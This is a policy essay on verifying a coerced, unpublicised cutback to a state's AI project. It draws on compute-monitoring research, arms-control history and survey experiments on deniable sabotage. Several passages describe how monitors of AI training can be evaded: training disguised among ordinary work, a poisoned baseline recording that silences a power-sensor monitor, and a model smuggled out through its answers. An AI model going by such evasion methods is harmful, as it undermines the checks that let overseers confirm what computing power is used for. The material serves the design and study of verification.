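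The method also needs a meter on the site's power supply that the operator can't tamper with. A government that has promised nothing has no reason to allow one, unless the two sides arrange inspections in confidence. Other proposals have the same limitation, because they depend on the developer's cooperation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips requires audited reports of how developers use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes publishing such figures.

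Even two governments that wanted to openly verify limits on each other's AI programs would struggle today. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026), the technical tools for verification aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. A coercing state without inspectors would have to rely on satellites and spies.

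Its spies may not notice much either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and can't be photographed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it had surprised them, although the United States had been following Chinese AI closely for years.

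Poor visibility can also hurt a target that is keeping to its concession. AI Frontiers gives the example of a government that stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and alarms a rival, which thinks the government is racing ahead. In the hypothetical case, the cabinet might halve its project as the rival wanted, then open a data center for hospitals and have its computers sabotaged again. A cabinet that expects such mistakes has less reason to comply.

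### Falling compute needs

The coercing state has to watch for smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3. The report concludes that monitors will have to cover more and more hardware to catch training at a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of a sixfold annual improvement makes this more urgent, but it is very uncertain, with results for different families of models ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50.

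Anthropic's recent figures suggest that leading developers already need less computation than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to an OpenAI proposal that developers use this measure to set common limits. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

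IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic now recommends that regulators set their threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure it had earlier called a starting point.

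A rough calculation shows why falling compute needs matter for the detection lag. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would take nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut compute needs sixfold in a year, the same site could then train an equally capable model in about seven weeks. With no improvement in algorithms it would still take nine and a half months, and with a fiftyfold improvement it would take less than a week. These figures leave out the experiments that precede the final training run, which also use a great deal of computing power.

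A rival that takes six months to notice a restart would probably have been in time to interrupt the nine-month run but would be much too late for the seven-week one.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. The post discusses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Plan A assumed that monitors would cover every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

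Supporters of Plan A are more optimistic about finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centers and partly because investigators could use chip companies' sales records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, report that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. If so, a government that resumed on a small scale would gain much less per month than one that restarted its main site, which lowers w and makes resuming less tempting.

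That reply is fair for smuggled chips but less reassuring for quiet concessions. Plan A would move nearly all chips to sites that foreign auditors can visit, whereas a cabinet that has announced a budget cut still has its chips in its own buildings and could go back to using all of them.

### Public promises and humiliation

Governments also break public promises. The United States joined the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Donald Trump had campaigned against the agreement and probably gained more support among his own voters than he lost by abandoning it. Audience costs fall mainly on the leader who made the promise, so a successor who always opposed it may face none.

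*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* raises this worry about negotiated agreements too. It identifies two main ways a negotiated slowdown could fail, a secret project and an open breakdown of the deal, and considers the breakdown the bigger and more underrated risk. Verification would not prevent a breakdown, because a government that leaves an agreement openly isn't hiding anything, but it would leave the other side in no doubt about what had happened. A rival relying on a quiet concession may find out months later that it has been undone.

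An open concession can also create demand for its reversal. Once voters know that their government gave in to a threat, opposition politicians can promise to restore the country's honor. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned a German air force. Many Germans across the political spectrum resented the treaty, and Adolf Hitler's public rejection of its military limits in March 1935 was popular.

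Humiliation can also make leaders more stubborn the next time. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Russia, which wasn't ready for war, publicly gave way. Historians often cite this retreat as one reason Russian leaders were so unwilling to back down again in July 1914.

Let G be the political reward for reversing a humiliating concession. For a concession that the public knows about, resuming pays when

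w × D + G > r × L + B

Secrecy makes both G, the political reward for defying a bully, and B, the penalty for breaking a promise, small. It therefore weakens a concession if B is larger than G and strengthens it if G is larger. In the example, suppose the expected harm of an attack is 30 and B is 30. A government that the rival would catch after four months gains 20 from its work, so it would normally keep an open promise, but it would break the promise if G were more than 40. Under secrecy, it would compare the gain of 20 with the expected harm of 30 and keep the concession.

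This is the best argument that a quiet concession might outlast an open one, but neither historical case is a clean test of it. Versailles followed a lost war and also took territory and money from Germany, so it is hard to say how much resentment the military limits caused by themselves. Germany had also secretly evaded those limits for years before Hitler rejected them. Russia never tried to undo the annexation of Bosnia. It learned from 1909 to resist later demands, which is a different problem for a coercing state.

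It is also unclear whether people would feel humiliated by a smaller AI project. Few voters have strong feelings about a training run, and many might welcome a slowdown. People would probably feel more humiliated in a country whose government had spent years presenting AI as proof of national greatness.

### The threat of another attack

A quiet concession can last without a promise if the target still fears the coercing state. The superpowers kept many of their Cold War understandings without signing anything, largely because each could still hurt the other. AI projects may be unusually exposed to such a continuing threat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. If the cabinet rebuilds its project at the same site, the rival will already know its location.

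How long the threat lasts depends on the kind of attack. Secret sabotage relies on weaknesses that the target doesn't know about. A government that has just had a summer of unexplained failures will be looking for them, and the pause gives it time. Suppose the chance of another successful attack starts at 60% and falls by five percentage points a month as the cabinet improves its security. After six months of restraint, the cabinet needs six months of unnoticed work to make resuming worthwhile, and after nine months it needs only three. A cabinet that understood this might comply only until it had fixed its computers.

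The rival could still bomb the site, and better software wouldn't prevent that. But the rival's denials have made a threat of open force less believable, and it would have to go to war over a restart it can't prove.

The rival might also repeat the sabotage whenever the project recovers. If each attack brings nine months of restraint, and the rival needs three more months to notice a restart and strike again, the project runs for only a quarter of the time. This would closely resemble the tabletop exercises Abecassis described. It would be expensive for the rival and would work less well each time if the target kept learning from the attacks.

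### When a few months are enough

The value of an easily reversed concession depends on what the coercing state wants it for. A rival that is four months behind and mainly wants to avoid losing the race would gain a great deal from even a six-month pause, because it could catch up before the target restarted.

A rival that considers the technology itself dangerous needs more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their plan to move computing power away from capabilities research, if it started in January 2027, would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. Governments that have openly agreed to slow down can do this because they are already talking to each other, but after a secret cutback neither side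 has admitted that there is anything to negotiate.

A pause may also delay a program by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a training run would take six months, and the cabinet postpones it for a year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a sixth during that year, the run takes one month, and the cabinet has its model after 13 months instead of six, a delay of only seven months. This assumes that the cabinet's engineers can use the improved methods, either because they kept working on algorithms during the pause or because others published theirs. The coercing state would get a longer delay if the cutback covered research as well as training, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a few dozen researchers had stopped work.

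## The view that a cutback can be quiet and still be checked

A cabinet that gives in to secret pressure can hide both the cutback to its AI project and the reason for it. Only the reason is embarrassing, so if the cabinet hides that but lets the rival check the cutback, it may avoid most of the political damage and still give the rival something to rely on. Britain did roughly this in the Alaska boundary dispute, where anyone could see the new border but few people had seen Roosevelt's letters.

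An AI project is harder to check than a border. The rival wants to know how many chips are training new models and whether that number stays down, and it can't learn this from satellites. So the cabinet has to supply some evidence without revealing why.

### Four devices

The cabinet has at least four ways to do this, and it could combine them.

| Device | What the rival learns | What the public learns | Main weakness |
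|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are slow to undo | Equipment has gone | A sale or a redesign | Valuable equipment is hard to give up without questions |
| Confidential inspection | The project is within the limit | Nothing, unless someone notices the inspectors | Many people have to keep quiet |
| A rule that binds both sides | The project is within the limit | Both governments have accepted a rule | The rival has to give something up too |
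| A private understanding | What the target has promised | Nothing | A leak can destroy it |

The cabinet could make a cutback slow to reverse by selling chips or removing equipment that only training needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests restricting how fast chips can exchange data, so that a site can run existing models but not train large new ones. A cabinet could replace the fast network at half its site with a slower one, sell the old equipment and tell the public only that the site will now serve hospitals. A rival with a source among the contractors or buyers would learn that training there would take months to resume. Larger disposals are hard to disguise, though, and Libya did not try to keep its disarmament quiet when it let the United States fly its nuclear equipment out of the country.

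Under confidential inspection, the cabinet tells a body trusted by both governments what its computers will be doing, and inspectors check this. The body tells the rival only whether the project is within the limit. The 1987 INF treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, set a precedent for answering one question and keeping the rest secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. It adds that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will be harmful. A checkable limit would therefore have to apply to chips or training rather than to what a model can do.

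A target can save face by joining a general rule instead of openly giving in to a demand. In the mid-1970s the United States discovered that South Korea was working toward a nuclear weapon. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes how the United States made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry depend on ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dozens of countries had already ratified it, so joining hardly looked like a surrender, and membership brought routine inspections. American officials avoided criticizing their ally officially, although they leaked the story to newspapers.

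A reciprocal measure goes further, because the other side accepts the same limit. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programs, and American pressure mainly angered them into cooperating with each other. They gave up the programs around 1990 and set up a joint agency whose inspectors check each country's sites. Their case shows that two wary neighbors can accept foreign inspectors when the inspections are mutual, although it isn't an example of successful coercion.

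In a private understanding, the two governments agree on a limit and on what will happen if one of them breaks it, and tell nobody. The best-known example is Kennedy's secret promise in 1962 to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and Richard Nixon reached another when they met in September 1969. Israel would neither test nor announce a nuclear weapon, and Nixon probably promised in return not to press it to give up its program. Henry Kissinger had written that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Israel kept its weapons, so this was a concession about publicity rather than about the program. But the United States could check the limit on testing without inspectors, because a nuclear test is hard to hide. For an AI project, the nearest equivalent might be a promise not to expand a particular site, which satellites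 could check.

The rival must also be able to carry out the agreed consequence without admitting to sabotage. For example, it could threaten to delay export licenses and give a bureaucratic reason for the delay. Leaks are harder to guard against. According to Carnegie and Carson, Brazil secretly agreed in 1975 to cancel an order for German nuclear reprocessing plants in exchange for American arms and security guarantees. The American press found out, and Brazil dropped the deal.

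### A body that can keep secrets

A cabinet that accepts confidential inspection has to trust the inspectors with its most valuable technology. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson explain why a government might do so. They argue that international organizations can help governments cooperate by keeping information secret, in addition to their more widely recognized role of making it public.

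A government that catches another breaking a rule often wants to expose the violation, because exposure puts pressure on the offender. But publishing the evidence may reveal its source, which the offender can then block. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. Officials recognized that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept the information to themselves. Publishing only the conclusion doesn't solve the problem, since other governments have little reason to believe an interested party's accusation without evidence.

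Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organization that receives the evidence and limits access to a few vetted staff. Its experts compare the evidence with what they know from other sources and may use it to decide where to inspect. The organization then publishes its findings without the sensitive details.

The vault can also help a government prove its innocence. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidizing its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that might have cleared it. A government that had really halved its AI project would have a similar problem, because the best proof would be in records that also reveal how its engineers train models.

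There is some evidence that sharing intelligence confidentially works. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, find that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the Cold War was ending just as the agency's powers grew, which may account for part of the fall.

A quiet AI cutback fits the theory less well. If an organization announced that the project was still at half its former size, people would ask who had set the limit. To avoid that question, the organization would have to report only to the two governments or publish the same kind of finding about many countries. The rival also has an unusual reason to tell inspectors little. It may know about the project through the same hidden access it used for the sabotage, and it could lose that access by giving even a discreet tip.

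The target might see the inspectors as the rival's agents. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2012 that Russia had objected when the IAEA, relying partly on member states' intelligence, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russian diplomats began calling the agency's approach "intelligence-driven". Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, acknowledges that sharing intelligence with inspectors is risky for both them and intelligence agencies, but considers it critical to verifying arms control. The question is still hypothetical for AI, which has no equivalent of the IAEA.

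### When secrecy reassures

Even without inspectors, a rival can learn something from the absence of hostile signs. A hostile government can act friendly, but *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that hiding hostile plans tends to make them worse. The government has to discuss its plans, and other states may overhear. It can reduce that risk by watching its staff and restricting who talks to whom, but this makes it harder to plan well. If a particular government has trouble keeping secrets, the absence of hostile signs is therefore evidence that it means no harm.

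Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the cabinet is planning a secret restart. If such a plan would leak within a year 70% of the time, a year without a leak should lower the rival's estimate to 23%. If the cabinet is so disciplined that the plan would leak only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

This is a problem for face-saving compliance, because a cabinet hiding a surrender takes the same precautions as one hiding a restart. Both hold meetings without minutes and keep the AI project's managers away from the intelligence chiefs. A rival that notices these precautions can't tell which secret the cabinet is protecting. The middle position helps because, if only the reason is secret, the engineers can discuss the cutback openly in hundreds of ordinary emails, and the rival can take some comfort from reading them.

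Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914. Early that month, Germany secretly promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the Kaiser then left for his usual summer cruise. Germany was at war less than four weeks later, so the example also shows the limits of such reassurance.

### Checking an AI project without publicity

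When researchers call a method for checking AI projects confidential, they usually mean that it protects models, data and code from theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. Such a method can still require foreigners in the data center, so a government that wants to keep a cutback secret also has to consider who would notice the checks.

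Counting chips attracts the least attention, since much of the work is reading sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15% of the total in specific data centers, though it looked only for large ones. A rival could use similar methods to confirm that the cabinet had sold its chips, but not to find out how the remaining chips were being used.

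Chips also report their own power use, temperature and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to 43% against the best disguise they tried, which mixes small updates to a model with a lot of ordinary use. The readings need no new equipment and could be sent abroad over the internet, but they come from software controlled by the chip's owner, who could cheat by sending old or invented readings.

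An external sensor is harder to fool. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. After learning from other disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the four disguises they tried. It caught 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, a version of the same mixing trick, and at least 98% after they added a rule for detecting when a model updates itself. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a government that used them would gain less from cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp say the method needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on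 site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that suits a private arrangement better. The owner declares what work the chip will do, and the inspector records what that work looks like and investigates anything different, so the inspector doesn't need to know in advance how someone might disguise training. On one chip, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be innocent, so the two governments could begin with a private question rather than an accusation.

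The weak point is the first set of recordings, which sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into half an hour of these recordings kept the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Someone the rival trusts therefore has to watch the recordings being made. The test also used a very small model on a single chip, whereas large projects train on many thousands.

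Confidential declarations could cover a whole site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The inspector gets only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and a secure facility reruns the corresponding computations to check whether the owner described them truthfully. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported one record in a thousand.

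Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. In the worst case, the owner of a very large site could smuggle out a whole model in under three days by hiding it in the AI's ordinary answers.

Inspectors could visit data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that both sides monitor data centers' existing fences and cameras to make sure that nobody moves chips in or out. It estimates that this would be feasible within two years and cites the START nuclear treaty as a precedent.

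| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What it misses | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Usable now, with large gaps | What the chips are doing | Almost nobody |
| Readings from the chips | Works in tests | False readings from a dishonest owner | A few engineers |
| Power sensors | Works on single chips | Training hidden in the first recording; large clusters are untested | Site staff |
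| Declarations with network hashes | A design only | Work whose results stay on site | Site staff |
| Visits and shared cameras | Visits now, shared cameras within about two years | Activity between visits; software changes | Site staff, and perhaps the neighbors |

None of these methods can reveal a site that the inspectors don't know about, a problem that grows as training needs fewer chips.

Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programs, which are simple and need no new technology. These programs are poorly suited to a quiet cutback, because an engineer who believes the limit is a budget decision has no reason to tell a foreign government when a colleague exceeds it.

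### Explaining the inspectors

The readings that are easiest to collect unnoticed are also the easiest to fake. Better evidence requires sensors and visitors, and a government that says it is cutting back to save money can't easily explain why foreigners are attaching equipment to its data centers' power cables. Guards and electricians will see them, and a journalist who hears about it may work out that the cutback was coerced.

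In the earlier example, a 12.5% chance of exposure was enough to make the vulnerable cabinet refuse. If everyone who knows about the coercion has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is about 12% with 13 people and exceeds 12.5% with 14. An inspection team and the managers of one data center would already be too many people.

The cabinet could invent a reason for the visits. Data centers already have many outside auditors, and an energy-efficiency study would be a good explanation for a power sensor. But the rival has to trust the results, so its own people or someone it has chosen would have to control the sensor and witness the first recordings. A domestic auditor who doesn't know about the rival couldn't fill that role. The pretext would also be a second lie that the opposition could discover.

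It is better to give the inspectors a real reason to be there. If a general rule requires inspections of every member, the inspectors don't need to know about any sabotage, and nobody else learns of the coercion. But routine inspection can be weak. Until 1991 the IAEA's inspectors checked only the nuclear sites that governments chose to declare, and Carnegie and Carson quote a former head of the agency who compared it in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

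### The hypothetical case under a reciprocal arrangement

Suppose that in the fall the cabinet sends the foreign minister back to the ambassador with an offer, instead of halving its project and blaming the budget. Both governments will halve the number of chips they use to train new models. They will announce this as a safety standard and invite other countries to join, and nobody will mention the summer's failures. Technicians from a neutral country will install sensors and cameras at the main sites. Each government will make its cut in five equal steps, and will take the next step only after the technicians have confirmed the other side's last one.

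The rival can't offer to stop attacks that it denies, but once sites are declared, both governments can promise not to interfere with each other's. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had a similar clause, in which each superpower promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check compliance. Neither admitted any wrongdoing by signing it. Cutting back in steps also lets the cabinet test the promise early, because it can see whether training has stopped failing after giving up a tenth of its project rather than half.

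In the earlier example, the vulnerable cabinet would lose 55 by complying secretly, so it complied only if it put the chance of continued attacks below 5%. Suppose that joining a public agreement has an audience cost of 10 rather than 5, because some voters dislike the terms, but that the agreement also halves the rival's project, which is worth 20 to the cabinet. The cabinet's net loss from complying falls to 40, and it now complies if it puts the chance of continued attacks below 20%.

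Cheating at a monitored site also becomes unattractive. The work is worth 5 a month, so a week of it unnoticed gains little more than 1. If the cabinet thinks an attack is 30% likely in response, it faces an expected loss of 30, plus another 30 for breaking a public promise.

The rival may well refuse. If it sabotaged the project because it was losing the race, it will be very unwilling to halve its own project. But if it was really afraid of the technology, the offer gives it more than it asked for, so the cabinet would learn something about the rival's motive from its answer.

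If the rival accepts, each side has to let outsiders near its most important computers a few months after one side sabotaged the other's. A technician who can install a power sensor may also be able to install something harmful, and a camera feed shows a saboteur where the equipment is. Using technicians from a neutral country helps only if the rival's intelligence service hasn't recruited any of them. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device so that each side can watch what the other's components send, which reduces the risk from network equipment but not from the technicians.

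False alarms could also weaken the arrangement. If each chip's monitor raised only one a year, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27 a day. Kimpson's monitor raised none in a test on chips that were answering users as declared, but the test lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out a rate of several an hour. The governments would have to decide which alarms to investigate, and they could miss real cheating among the alarms they ignored.

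Legislators will ask why the government wants this agreement now, after refusing to discuss limits in the spring. "The other side is doing it too" is a decent and truthful answer. If the sabotage later becomes public, the opposition can say that the government signed under duress, but the opposition will have to explain why the rival also gave up half its project.

Suppose a training run fails in the fourth month for no clear reason, two weeks before the cabinet is due to make its next cut. The cabinet can ask for an investigation under the non-interference clause without mentioning what happened in the summer. But a saboteur who left no proof the first time may leave none now, and the failure could equally be an ordinary bug.

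## Whether denial lowers the domestic price of yielding

The examples so far used invented audience costs. Survey experiments come closer to evidence. Researchers describe a fictional crisis to people, vary one detail at random and compare the answers, so any difference larger than chance would produce comes from that detail. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about a sabotaged AI project, so the crises below involve sunken tankers, an explosion at a military base and a seized island.

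These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. When an attacker denies responsibility, people may be less eager to retaliate, more willing to do what the attacker wants, or more forgiving of a leader who has already done it. Face-saving compliance depends mainly on forgiveness. If voters merely don't demand revenge, the cabinet can repair its computers and carry on training, and the rival has avoided a fight but gained nothing else.

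### Whether people want to hit back

Three experiments on representative samples of Americans in 2022 and 2023 provide the best evidence that even an implausible denial calms people. Respondents read that warships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two, and that independent observers thought the attackers looked Iranian. Some then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and others that the minister had denied involvement. The researchers asked how strongly respondents favored condemning Iran, imposing sanctions, launching airstrikes, or declaring war and invading, and combined the answers into a 100-point scale.

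One variation replaced Iran with Qatar, which has much better relations with the United States. Another kept Iran but made the evidence overwhelming, with eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative reporters all pointing to Tehran.

| Suspected attacker | Evidence | Respondents | Drop in support for escalation after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Observers' reports | 954 | Nearly 14 points |
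| Qatar | Observers' reports | 477 | About 21 points |
| Iran | Overwhelming | 492 | Less than 3.5 points |

The researchers considered three ways a denial might work: it could make people doubt who was responsible, worry less that their country would look weak if it did nothing, or feel less insulted. They estimated that when observers' reports pointed to Iran, doubt accounted for 32% of the denial's effect, reputation for 22% and insult for 10%. When the reports pointed to Qatar, doubt accounted for an estimated 60%, probably because people found Qatar's denial more believable.

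When the evidence that Iran was responsible was overwhelming, the drop in support for escalation did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance, and the denial no longer made the attack feel less insulting. The denial still made some people less sure that Iran was responsible, despite the satellite images. Without this doubt, the denial might even have made people keener to escalate, although that result could be due to chance.

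A failed training run leaves the public far more room for doubt than a sunken tanker, so a denial should work well on voters who hear rumors of sabotage. But the researchers compared flat denials with open admissions, and they expected silence, or refusing to confirm or deny, to have less effect. The rival in the hypothetical case said nothing after the summer's failures, which may calm the public less than an indignant denial would.

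Pischedda and Cheon found no calming effect from denial. In May 2022 they gave 854 US residents a story about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was funneling weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but couldn't rule out an accident. Whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility made no significant difference to support for an American airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for going to war with Russian forces there.

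The studies most likely disagree because they asked about different attackers. Americans can imagine bombing Iran or Qatar without risking a nuclear war, so a denial could change their answers. Many of them would oppose bombing Russian forces whatever Moscow said. The tanker researchers expected denial to matter less against a stronger opponent. Pischedda and Cheon also asked only about airstrikes and war, whereas the tanker scale included milder responses.

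Putin's warning may have mattered too, because a denial is less convincing from someone who has just made a threat. But respondents who read the denial could still believe there had been an accident, which should have calmed them. Also, most Americans had already made up their minds about Russia by May 2022. The two sets of experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

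For AI, the Russian scenario is probably the better guide to retaliation. The states most likely to sabotage each other's largest AI projects are nuclear-armed great powers. Their citizens already have good reason not to want a war, so denial may add little restraint.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a related question. The cadets read that attackers had crossed the Somali border and caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The attack was deniable because of its method or because someone other than a state's own army carried it out, but nobody in the story denied anything.

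Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense. They count a response as escalation if it is more overt than the attack, such as bombing in response to a cyberattack or striking Iran for something its proxies did. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed one. Because the measure tracks overtness, the conclusion doesn't quite mean that the cadets were more inclined to retaliate after deniable attacks.

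The measure itself creates part of that gap, since a cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army cannot choose a higher step. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would produce. After a cyberattack by Iran's proxies, 54% escalated, compared with 43% at random. After an armed attack by the same proxies, only 9% did, compared with 29% at random. The pattern holds after this comparison, but a majority of cadets wanted a military response in every version of the story, and making the attack cyber did not significantly increase that majority.

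Deniability had a clearer effect on whom the cadets wanted to strike. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% favored an armed strike on Iran. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents attacked, only 7% favored striking Iran, although most cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. They preferred to strike the insurgents. Their written explanations were mostly about deterrence and proportion, and one cadet warned that "to do nothing lets them think it's okay to do it again".

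If real officers reason like this, generals will often advise a cabinet whose AI project has been sabotaged to make a limited reply, and rarely to go to war. Secretly sabotaging the rival's project would fit that advice very well.

### Whether people want to give in

Pischedda and Cheon also asked whether the United States should stop the flow of weapons, as Putin wanted. Respondents were less likely to favor this when Russia denied responsibility for the explosion than when it claimed responsibility. Skeptics of unclaimed pressure would expect this result, since a denial can make an attacker look timid or untrustworthy.

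This result is serious evidence against the idea that denial makes compliance easier, but it tests only part of that idea. Putin had made his demand in public, so cutting off the weapons would have looked like surrender whether or not Russia admitted the explosion. The denial could therefore make the threat less frightening without making compliance less embarrassing. In terms of the earlier inequality, the experiment is fairly good evidence that denial lowers p, the target's estimate of the chance of further harm. It provides little evidence about A, the audience cost, when nobody has made a public demand.

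Respondents also answered as if they were making the decision themselves. A cabinet that quietly halves its AI project doesn't need voters to agree that the country should yield to a rival, as long as they don't realize the question came up.

How likely people are to realize who carried out an unclaimed attack depends partly on how angry they are. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (*Can you have it both ways?*, 2024) asked why victims of such attacks often seem sure who did it while everyone else has doubts. The usual answer is that victims have better intelligence. Pischedda and colleagues thought anger might also make people feel certain and look for someone to blame. To separate the two explanations, they gave victims and bystanders identical information.

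In December 2019, 402 American adults read about a fictional bombing with hundreds of casualties, either in "your country" or in "a foreign country". Intelligence and media reports pointed to an invented terrorist group, which claimed the attack in some versions but not in others. When the group made no claim, 51% of people reading about an attack on their own country blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34% of people reading about an attack on a foreign country. When the group claimed the attack, there was no significant difference.

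People in the victim country were also more likely than bystanders to name anger as their main feeling (33% to 20%). Anger accounted for about a quarter of the gap in unclaimed attacks. Bystanders were more than twice as likely to report confusion.

Foreign governments will probably doubt the coercing state's guilt, as it wants them to. The target's leaders want their own voters to doubt it too, but those voters are the people most inclined to be sure of it. The denial could therefore protect the coercing state abroad better than it protects the target's leaders at home, which would be a problem for face-saving compliance.

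A failed training run kills nobody and causes no visible destruction. Unless the sabotage shuts down something people use every day, most voters will have little to be angry about. Pischedda and colleagues suggest studying attacks that cause no physical destruction, and their terrorist scenario is very different from a corrupted data center.

Leaders also influence how angry the public gets. Drawing on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough, even if the provocation is exaggerated or long past. A government that accuses its rival of sabotage in the summer will therefore find it harder to convince the public in the fall that it is limiting its AI program because of a budget review.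 To keep that explanation available, it needs to stay quiet even before the cabinet has decided whether to yield.

### Whether people forgive leaders who give in

Other experiments take the leader's retreat as given and test which explanations the public will accept. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran one in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Respondents approved more of a Chinese leader who backed down in any of four ways than of one who simply made concessions. The leader could threaten economic sanctions instead of using force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cite the harm conflict would do to its development, or accept mediation by the United Nations.

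Backing down under American military threats instead lowered approval below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American threats could make it harder for them to back down.

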